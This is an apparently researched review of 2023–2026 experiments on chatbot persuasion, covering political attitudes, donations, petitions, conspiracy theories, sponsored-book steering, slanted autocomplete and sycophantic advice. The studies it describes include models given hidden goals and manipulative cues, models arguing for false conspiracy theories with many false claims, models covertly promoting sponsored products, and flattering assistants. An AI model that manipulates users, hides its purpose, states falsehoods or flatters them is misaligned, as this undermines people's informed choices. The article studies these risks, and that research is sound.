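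The format probably matters too. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, which a person can prepare in advance. A model's ability to produce 300 words in a second helps it a lot in a live chat, but not when both sides send one prepared message. Hölbling and colleagues found that models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, but only in an analysis that estimated six quantities from 12 results. When they tested format alone, it made no significant difference.

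A model may also persuade people without looking like the better debater. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), raters judged anonymised debates between a language model and human experts. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21. Raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but not for convincingness or evidence. Judging a contest between two sides is a different task from answering someone who argues for only one.

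### Asking for real money

People can change an attitude rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a fourth experiment that measured donations. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either one of 18 canvassers from the firm or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

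Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is quite uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between them is much more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence. Most of this difference came from larger gifts, as the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

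This is better evidence than a rating, since people gave up money they could have kept. But they had only just received the money, and it was at most a pound, so we can't tell from this whether a chatbot could get someone to set up a monthly payment. The setting also favoured the AI. Canvassers are used to speaking, but here they had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start a reply while the other person was writing. Friends and doctors, whom people know and trust, might also do better than any of the strangers in these experiments.

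### Is it the amount of information?

Both of Hackenburg's teams argue that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions for the model, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen first and argue later. One set was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the simple instruction. Appealing to moral values and listening first each did worse than the simple instruction.

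The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few strategies the plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions, including different models and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

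In one condition of the 2026 experiments, researchers tested this by limiting the AI's messages to roughly the length and speed of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |

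Restricting the AI to human speed and length cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. In an interview, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says that under this restriction "the gap disappeared entirely", and suggests that AI companies and regulators could use it as a safeguard. But the gap disappeared only for coached debaters. Uncoached debaters had trailed the unrestricted AI by 6.0 points in the previous experiment, so the restricted AI may still have had a small edge over them. The safeguard also has a practical drawback, since few people would want a chatbot that took a minute and a half to write three sentences.

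The restriction changed more than the number of claims. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned, which fits the explanation. But they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by 6 to 7 points each, so some of the lost persuasion could have come from boredom. Removing 25 claims reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. This is well below the 0.30 in the earlier experiments, so each extra claim may add less than the one before.

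Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence against the information account. They used the same instruction to provide facts and found no overall benefit. GPT-5's effect was 11.0 percentage points with this instruction and 20.4 with a plain instruction to persuade. For GPT-4.1, the effects were 12.7 and 17.1 points. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the instruction to provide facts in both experiments, but the differences could be due to chance.

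To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest association. But a chatbot may wait until someone agrees before asking her to act, in which case persuasion would cause the call to action and not the reverse. A similar but weaker objection applies to the result for sources and numbers, since a chatbot may cite more evidence to people who resist, which could hide an effect.

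The amount of information is probably a major reason models do better than people who have to type. It accounts for the pattern across many models and types of persuader, and the experimental restriction supports the same conclusion. It is a less reliable guide to making a given model more persuasive, because GPT-5's results suggest that telling the model to use facts can displace other things it does well.

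Even if the number of claims matters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues can't tell why. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The reason affects whether this counts as manipulation. If people give way because they can't evaluate 37 claims, the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation.

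### More persuasive but less accurate

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Picking the most persuasive replies also lowered the open models' accuracy, but only by about 2 percentage points.

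The errors do not seem to cause the persuasion. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive, and telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive either. A simpler explanation for the errors is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. They were talking under time pressure and had little reason to check anything, so they might do better on a decision that mattered to them. For now, though, the accuracy of a persuasive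 chatbot depends mostly on the people who build and instruct it.

### Tailoring, interaction and arguing back

The evidence is mixed, but the largest experiments suggest that chatbots become only slightly more persuasive when they use personal information to tailor their arguments to each individual. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models each participant's initial rating and reasons for it. In some versions they also trained the models on data that included age, gender and political party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

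An earlier experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that personal information mattered more. As Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates* reports, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents, especially when it could adapt its arguments to the person. But Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 participants in each of that study's comparisons, which is too few to measure a small effect precisely. The larger experiments are a better guide for political issues, but they don't cover what a chatbot might learn about someone over months of private conversation, which is much more than a few survey answers.

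In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both tailoring and interaction. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers expressing political views in class. Some participants read a generic message and others read a message written for them personally. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that gets people to find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other three was clearly better than the generic message.

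This is compatible with the finding that conversation is about 50% more persuasive than a written message, because Argyle and colleagues' experiments could only reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. If a written message has an effect of 3 points, a conversation that is 50% more persuasive adds only 1.5, which they would probably have missed. Tailoring that adds 5%, as in the larger experiments, would add only 0.15 points. The disagreement is about why GPT-4 had such a small effect overall. The model was older, and Americans are deeply divided on both issues.

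It is also unclear whether interaction itself makes conversations more persuasive. A model can make far more claims in seven turns than in 200 words, so the advantage could come from the extra content. A fair test would compare a conversation with a written message containing the same claims.

Another explanation is that people argue less with a machine. Geoff Tomaino and a co-author had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with a person. According to Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many believed that an AI can't really hold an opinion or has a fixed one, so they saw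 little point in trying to change its mind.

Because the replies came from the same source in both groups, this is good evidence that the belief itself has an effect. But it can't be the main reason AI beat the debaters, since nobody told those participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. Some may have guessed, because a 300-word reply arrived within a second. The restricted AI seemed more human to participants, so part of its loss could have come from people arguing back more. Long, fast messages may also leave people less chance to object, whoever they think wrote them. People also let an argument go more easily when it is about exercise than about immigration, so Tomaino's result may not carry over to subjects on which they have strong views.

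### From the experiment to ordinary life

All these effects depend on someone having the conversation. In the 2026 experiments, people typically spent 14 minutes discussing a political issue they hadn't picked. Few would do that in their own time, and those who would are probably unusually interested in politics or already agree with the position being argued.

A difference in how many people each method reaches can easily outweigh a difference in persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues' chatbots shifted support for the college fees policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video shifted it by 13.5. If two people finish the conversation for every three who watch the video, the two methods change about the same number of minds. A campaign can show a video to millions of people who are waiting to watch something else. Persuading even a small fraction of them to chat with a bot about college fees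 would be much harder. But people already ask chatbots about politics, so a company that wanted to influence them would not need to attract their attention.

That possibility differs from the one these experiments tested, because someone who asks a chatbot for information isn't expecting an argument, and the chatbot may not make one openly. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip its arguments into ordinary conversations, the effect was far smaller than that of one open attempt. Participants in these experiments also heard only one side, whereas during a real campaign they might hear one chatbot argue for a policy and another argue against it. The experiments can't show how much of a 10-point shift would survive opposing arguments. Even without any opposition, more than half of the shift had disappeared after a month.

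## Experiments with manipulative outputs and real choices

The chatbots in those experiments had instructions to persuade, and researchers mostly measured whether people's ratings changed. That doesn't show whether manipulation works better than honest argument, or whether people whose ratings change also choose differently. Several experiments published in 2026 examined one or both of these questions.

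### Do manipulative cues change more minds?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three topics each in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, the choice between food supplements described earlier, and how to divide imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group talked with a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro instructed to promote one side with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked with a version that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or make up information. The third read cards slanted towards one side.

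A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version given only a hidden goal, so a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation. In simulated conversations, where rates were higher overall, the model used cues in 22.3% of replies when it had a hidden goal, but in only 1.9% when it was told to help the person decide.

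The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side switched to the promoted one, and how many people in each group committed some of their bonus money.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides: policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched sides: finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched sides: health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Committed money: policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
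| Committed money: finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Committed money: health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The version of the model told to manipulate used more than three times as many manipulative cues as the other version, but this made little difference to most outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions on 12 outcomes and found a clear difference on only three, two of them in health. Manipulation may still have helped a little, since the version told to manipulate did at least as well on all 12. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error was about 6 points, so the study could have missed small effects such as the 3-point gaps in switching on policy and finance.

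The health results are odd, because the version with only a goal did worse than the cards. Participants also rated it only 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 for the same version in the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions and repeat itself. The version told to manipulate scored 3.3, so it may have done better in health because it was easier to talk to rather than because of its manipulative cues.

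No group had a model that argued openly and honestly, so the experiments compare more manipulation with less. They can't show how much hiding the goal added to either version's effect.

Some cues may work better than others. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Maligning other groups and sowing doubt about a person's surroundings, such as the news media, correlated with more change in beliefs. The cues may not have caused these differences, since a model might appeal to guilt because someone keeps disagreeing. Akbulut and colleagues also corrected this analysis after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested.

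The cue counts are uncertain too. The model that searched for cues labelled 95% of clear examples correctly, but it agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a harder set. Such errors tend to make real relationships harder to detect, so there is only weak evidence that any individual cue does or doesn't matter.

Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine people who talked with a model and people who read cards, so they don't show whether a chatbot influences people differently in different countries.

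Akbulut and colleagues measured everything in a single session, so they don't know whether any of the changes lasted.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Experiments in 2024 showed that chatbots could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. If honest argument has a natural advantage, it should show up when one side argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people, and a language model then argued for or against it.

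The researchers started with people who were unsure, which let them randomly assign the same kind of person to either side. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale and how many of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
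|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

These figures compare people's answers before and after the conversation, without a control group. Costello and colleagues did not include one because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. The comparison between the two sides is more reliable because it uses random assignment.

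Neither side consistently changed average beliefs more, but arguments against the theories produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants in that experiment rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial. This pattern reversed when the researchers combined all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the model did not argue for its assigned side.

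OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. But an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, and barely affected the model's ability to argue against the theories.

Costello and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the 15% of conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. But their figures suggest that weaker persuasion mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the earlier effect. This weaker effect accounts for roughly 4 points of the 7-point drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't comply account for the other 3.

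A model can still mislead people without saying anything false. It can pick out suspicious-looking facts, leave out context, or pair two true claims so that they seem to support a third. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, about the average for all its conversations. Checking each claim for accuracy would therefore catch only some of this manipulation.

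Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, although it had permission to invent evidence. It argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses this task. This matters because someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory won't instruct the model to be accurate.

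A correction also reversed the effect. After the experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came almost immediately, from researchers who admitted to the deception. People misled in ordinary life may never hear a correction, or may hear one months later from someone they don't trust. Because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct the false beliefs, the experiments also can't show how long those beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

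### Steering a purchase

A company's more ordinary reason to influence its users is to sell them things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. One in five of the books that came up was randomly chosen to be "sponsored", so sponsored books should have matched people's tastes as well as the others. Someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

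| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The conversation format alone had little effect. The large increase came when the chatbot was instructed to promote certain books, and its size was similar for all five models tested. One of these models, GPT-5.2, steered people towards a sponsor's product despite the safeguards that had stopped it from promoting conspiracy theories.

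The chatbots mostly did this without inventing facts. They described sponsored books in glowing terms, matched them to what the reader had said, and gave the alternatives short, flat descriptions or added warnings about them. The treatment of the alternatives was most strongly associated with what people chose. But the chatbots selected when to use each technique, so this doesn't prove that disparaging the other books changed people's choices. This selective treatment also makes it hard to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Each description might be fair on its own, but a reader who thinks the advice is neutral will misjudge the comparison.

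Only 22% of people who talked with the promotional chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when it had instructions to hide its purpose. Those instructions also made the chatbot less effective, because it had to praise the sponsored books less and describe the others more fully. People chose sponsored books 61% of the time without the instructions and 41% with them. Random choice would have given 20%, so hiding the purpose roughly halved the chatbot's effect.

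The "Sponsored" label may have reduced the chatbot's influence somewhat, but the 5.7-point difference is within the margin of error, and the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the chatbot with most of its influence.

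To find out how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 for the book. About a third kept it, with no clear difference between the five groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because people would have given up books they didn't want.

The test does not support a conclusion this strong. People chose between their book and a dollar, not between their book and the one they would have chosen without the chatbot. Someone who preferred either book to the dollar could still have ended up with the one she liked less. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people took the dollar, which suggests that many did not much care which book they got. A choice like that is easier to change than a choice of pension or medicine.

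The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a promotional chatbot, compared with a statistically uncertain 1.2 points in the search group. About 35% had kept the book before the reveal, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds, while most stood by their choice after learning how the chatbot had influenced it. The share also fell by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot had merely shown sponsored books first, so some people seem to have disliked finding out about sponsorship in a chat even when the chatbot hadn't argued for the book.

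### Comparing answers with actions

The book experiment shows that a chatbot can change a real choice, at least when people don't already have strong preferences. Political actions are a harder test, since people often have settled views. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, involved 14,779 people in the UK and covered topics from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. The chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The researchers counted a signature only if someone completed the form on a separate website. Their first experiment also measured three other actions that would benefit the organisation behind the petition.

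| Action | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Leaving money with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Giving some of one's own bonus | +4.9% of the bonus |
| Clicking up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation | +2.3 clicks |

The effect seems smaller for actions that require money or effort, though the units differ. The result for clicking also disappeared when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty. Another possible explanation for the smaller effect is that these chatbots were asking for a signature, so any donation was a side effect. In the contest described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot that asked directly for money raised more than professional canvassers did.

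The petition experiments also suggest that supplying facts may not be the best way to get people to act. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions. But it increased signing by 12 points, about the same as the others (13 points). In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the same instruction was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

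Some of the other strategies barely changed attitudes (the weakest moved them by 0.02 SD), yet all of them increased signing. They included helping people plan when and how to act, getting them to make a series of small commitments, and asking them to imagine regretting doing nothing. Combining all the strategies worked best, but not by much, so the choice of strategy may matter less than having a chatbot ask at all.

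An experiment that measured only attitudes would therefore have missed most of the effect of some of these strategies. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes about a minute, and the form is already on the screen. The researchers did not test whether people would later go to a meeting or change their vote.

In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot clearly affected what participants did with their money only in finance. It made them more willing to stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had just made, with a chance of doubling it. In the policy and health experiments, participants had to give up the bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement, and the chatbot's effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

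Their petition result is harder to interpret. People who talked with a model were about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely than people who read cards to sign a petition for the side the model promoted. But the researchers always offered a petition that matched the person's final view, so anyone who had switched sides could sign for the new one. Part of this effect is therefore the change in attitude measured a second time.

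Costello and colleagues found a more reassuring difference between belief and behaviour. In their last experiment, they asked people to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case for the theory from Claude, Grok or Gemini substantially raised belief in it. But the share of people willing to post in favour of it rose by less than 9 percentage points with Claude and Grok, which could be chance, and did not clearly change with Gemini. Hearing the case against the theory lowered that share by 23.9 points.

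People may be more careful about what they say in public because it could embarrass them. That would limit how far a false belief spreads after a chatbot persuades someone of it. However, the researchers measured only stated intentions, because they could not ethically encourage people to publish conspiracy theories. People can also act on a private belief without posting about it, for instance by refusing a vaccine.

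### How companies and lawmakers define the risk

Companies and lawmakers have to decide which of these effects count as dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the list of risks it tracks in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

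The framework recommends the same protection against theft for a model that crosses this threshold as for one that could greatly help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind decided against stricter, more expensive security because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

Google used Akbulut and colleagues' methods to test Gemini 3 Pro, and it still assesses new models for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on this risk that covers Google's own assessment and testing by outside organisations.

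It is difficult to judge from such experiments whether a model has reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments to be harmless, and nobody knows what result in them would predict severe harm elsewhere. The company has to make that judgment itself. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

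In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities in its safety framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. These rules can apply to every conversation, including ones that could never cause large-scale harm. But unlike a tracked threshold, they don't commit the company to measuring how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

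Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI practices that use subliminal or manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when these practices cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It is therefore mainly a test of outcome harm. The chatbot in the earlier example that frightened a smoker into quitting would probably be legal under Article 5.

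The same condition would probably exclude from the ban a shopping assistant that secretly steered people towards a $7 book, even if hardly anyone noticed, though consumer law might still forbid it. An assistant that costs each of its millions of users a few dollars is a harder case. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. Whether the ban covers such an assistant depends on whether regulators and courts also add up the harms.

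## Experiments with slanted or flattering assistants

People often ask an assistant for help with a task or problem without expecting it to persuade them, but it can still influence them. A slanted assistant pulls all its users towards the same side of an issue. If the assistant is sycophantic, it favours whichever side the user is already on, which could push people who disagree further apart.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

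In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text, which she could accept word by word with the tab key. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society, and for the other, that it was bad.

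Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in their posts. Some of this was convenience, since those who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistants also shifted their answers to a later survey question. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on attitudes was 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one.

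Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who shared the assistant's view, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. About 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so demand effects are less of a concern than in studies where a chatbot argues openly.

The control group saw no arguments, so the experiment could not separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading what it suggested. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others that addressed this. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some wrote with suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list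 of the assistant's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. The list moved them less, so writing with the assistant seems to have an effect beyond that of reading its arguments.

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income also shifted views by about half a point. The comparison is loose, because people may hold weaker views on school tests than on a basic income.

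Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected. But in Jakesch and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted the least, which suggests that this group began with less favourable views of the assistant's position than average, and that would make a shift harder to find.

The researchers offer three explanations for why writing changes attitudes. People may adjust their views to fit what they wrote, they may infer their views from it, or the assistant's arguments may be freshest in their minds. If the last explanation is right, the effect should fade as people forget the arguments.

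The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Some participants were warned about the bias before writing and others were told about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Because the participants were split into several groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but its results give little reason to rely on a general notice that suggestions may be biased. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning next to each slanted suggestion would work better.

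The researchers deliberately gave the assistants in these experiments a strong slant. In Jakesch and colleagues' early tests, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's opinion when the writer argued firmly against the assigned slant, and they had to insert a second hidden instruction throughout the text to stop it. The experiments show what a company could do with a writing assistant, but an ordinary assistant might mostly echo its user.

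### Asking a biased chatbot for help with a decision

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested people who used a chatbot for information or advice, rather than for help writing something they already wanted to say. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased.

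In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. They made a first allocation, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then made a final allocation. The table shows how each service's share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
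| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Only half of these changes differed clearly from the results with the neutral chatbot: education and veterans for Democrats, and education and public safety for Republicans. Nearly half of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. The money was imaginary, so they lost nothing by following the advice.

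The biased versions used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative version dwelt on safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one on equality. The chatbots that promoted sponsored books worked in much the same way.

In the other task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% began by asking what the subject was. The conservative version moved members of both parties away from policies that liberals usually support. The liberal version had no more effect on those policies than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. That shift may not reflect bias, since people may have liked some of the policies once they knew what they were, such as the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife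 trafficking. But it shows that even a "neutral" chatbot can change opinions on an unfamiliar subject without anyone instructing it to.

About 54% of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. This is weak evidence, because the group was not random and included fewer than 100 people from each party. The autocomplete experiment gives a better reason to think that knowing about a slant does not protect people much, because the researchers chose at random whom to warn and the warnings failed.

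### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Most assistants are not instructed to favour a party, but many favour their users, partly because training on approval rewards agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which describes the version published in *Science*, reports that the models did so 49% more often than humans. The preprint's figures suggest that the gap is in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time and models about 47 points more. The other requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the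 human rate was zero, while the models' rate was 51%.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such endorsement. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of the flattering version, compared with the other (1 to 7 scale) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
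|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why people felt less need to apologise. The published version brings the total to more than 2,400 participants. According to The Decoder, the effect was no smaller when the replies sounded neutral and machine-like, or when people knew the advice came from an AI.

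It is harder to tell which chatbot caused the difference, because everyone in these experiments received advice. The flattering version may have made people surer of themselves, the other version may have made them doubt themselves, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) raise this objection in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The flattering version endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, so the results suggest that users of those models come away more self-righteous than they would after talking to a tougher adviser. The results don't show that users come away worse than if they had asked nobody. The experiment with real conflicts also didn't establish who was right, so some of the people who became more convinced may have had good reason to be.

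### How agreement can harden a view

A chatbot's agreement can make someone more confident without giving her any new reason to be. Suppose she sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She thinks "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. She tells the chatbot that her guess is the first rule, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example. Every example of the first rule goes up by two, but only, say, one in five examples of the second does. The new example therefore raises the odds on her guess from 1:1 to 5:1, so she is now 83% sure. A second such example takes her to 96%.

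Her arithmetic is correct only if the chatbot drew its examples from the true rule. If it picked them to fit her guess, they would have looked the same whichever rule was true, so she should still be at 50%. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, without assuming any vanity or wishful thinking. When reasoners don't realise that the examples follow their own guesses, each grows surer of a guess, but their average belief gets no closer to the truth.

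They tested it on 557 people using the same puzzle, where the true rule was "any even numbers". Participants made three guesses and saw new examples from GPT-5.1 between guesses.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a random list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
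| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

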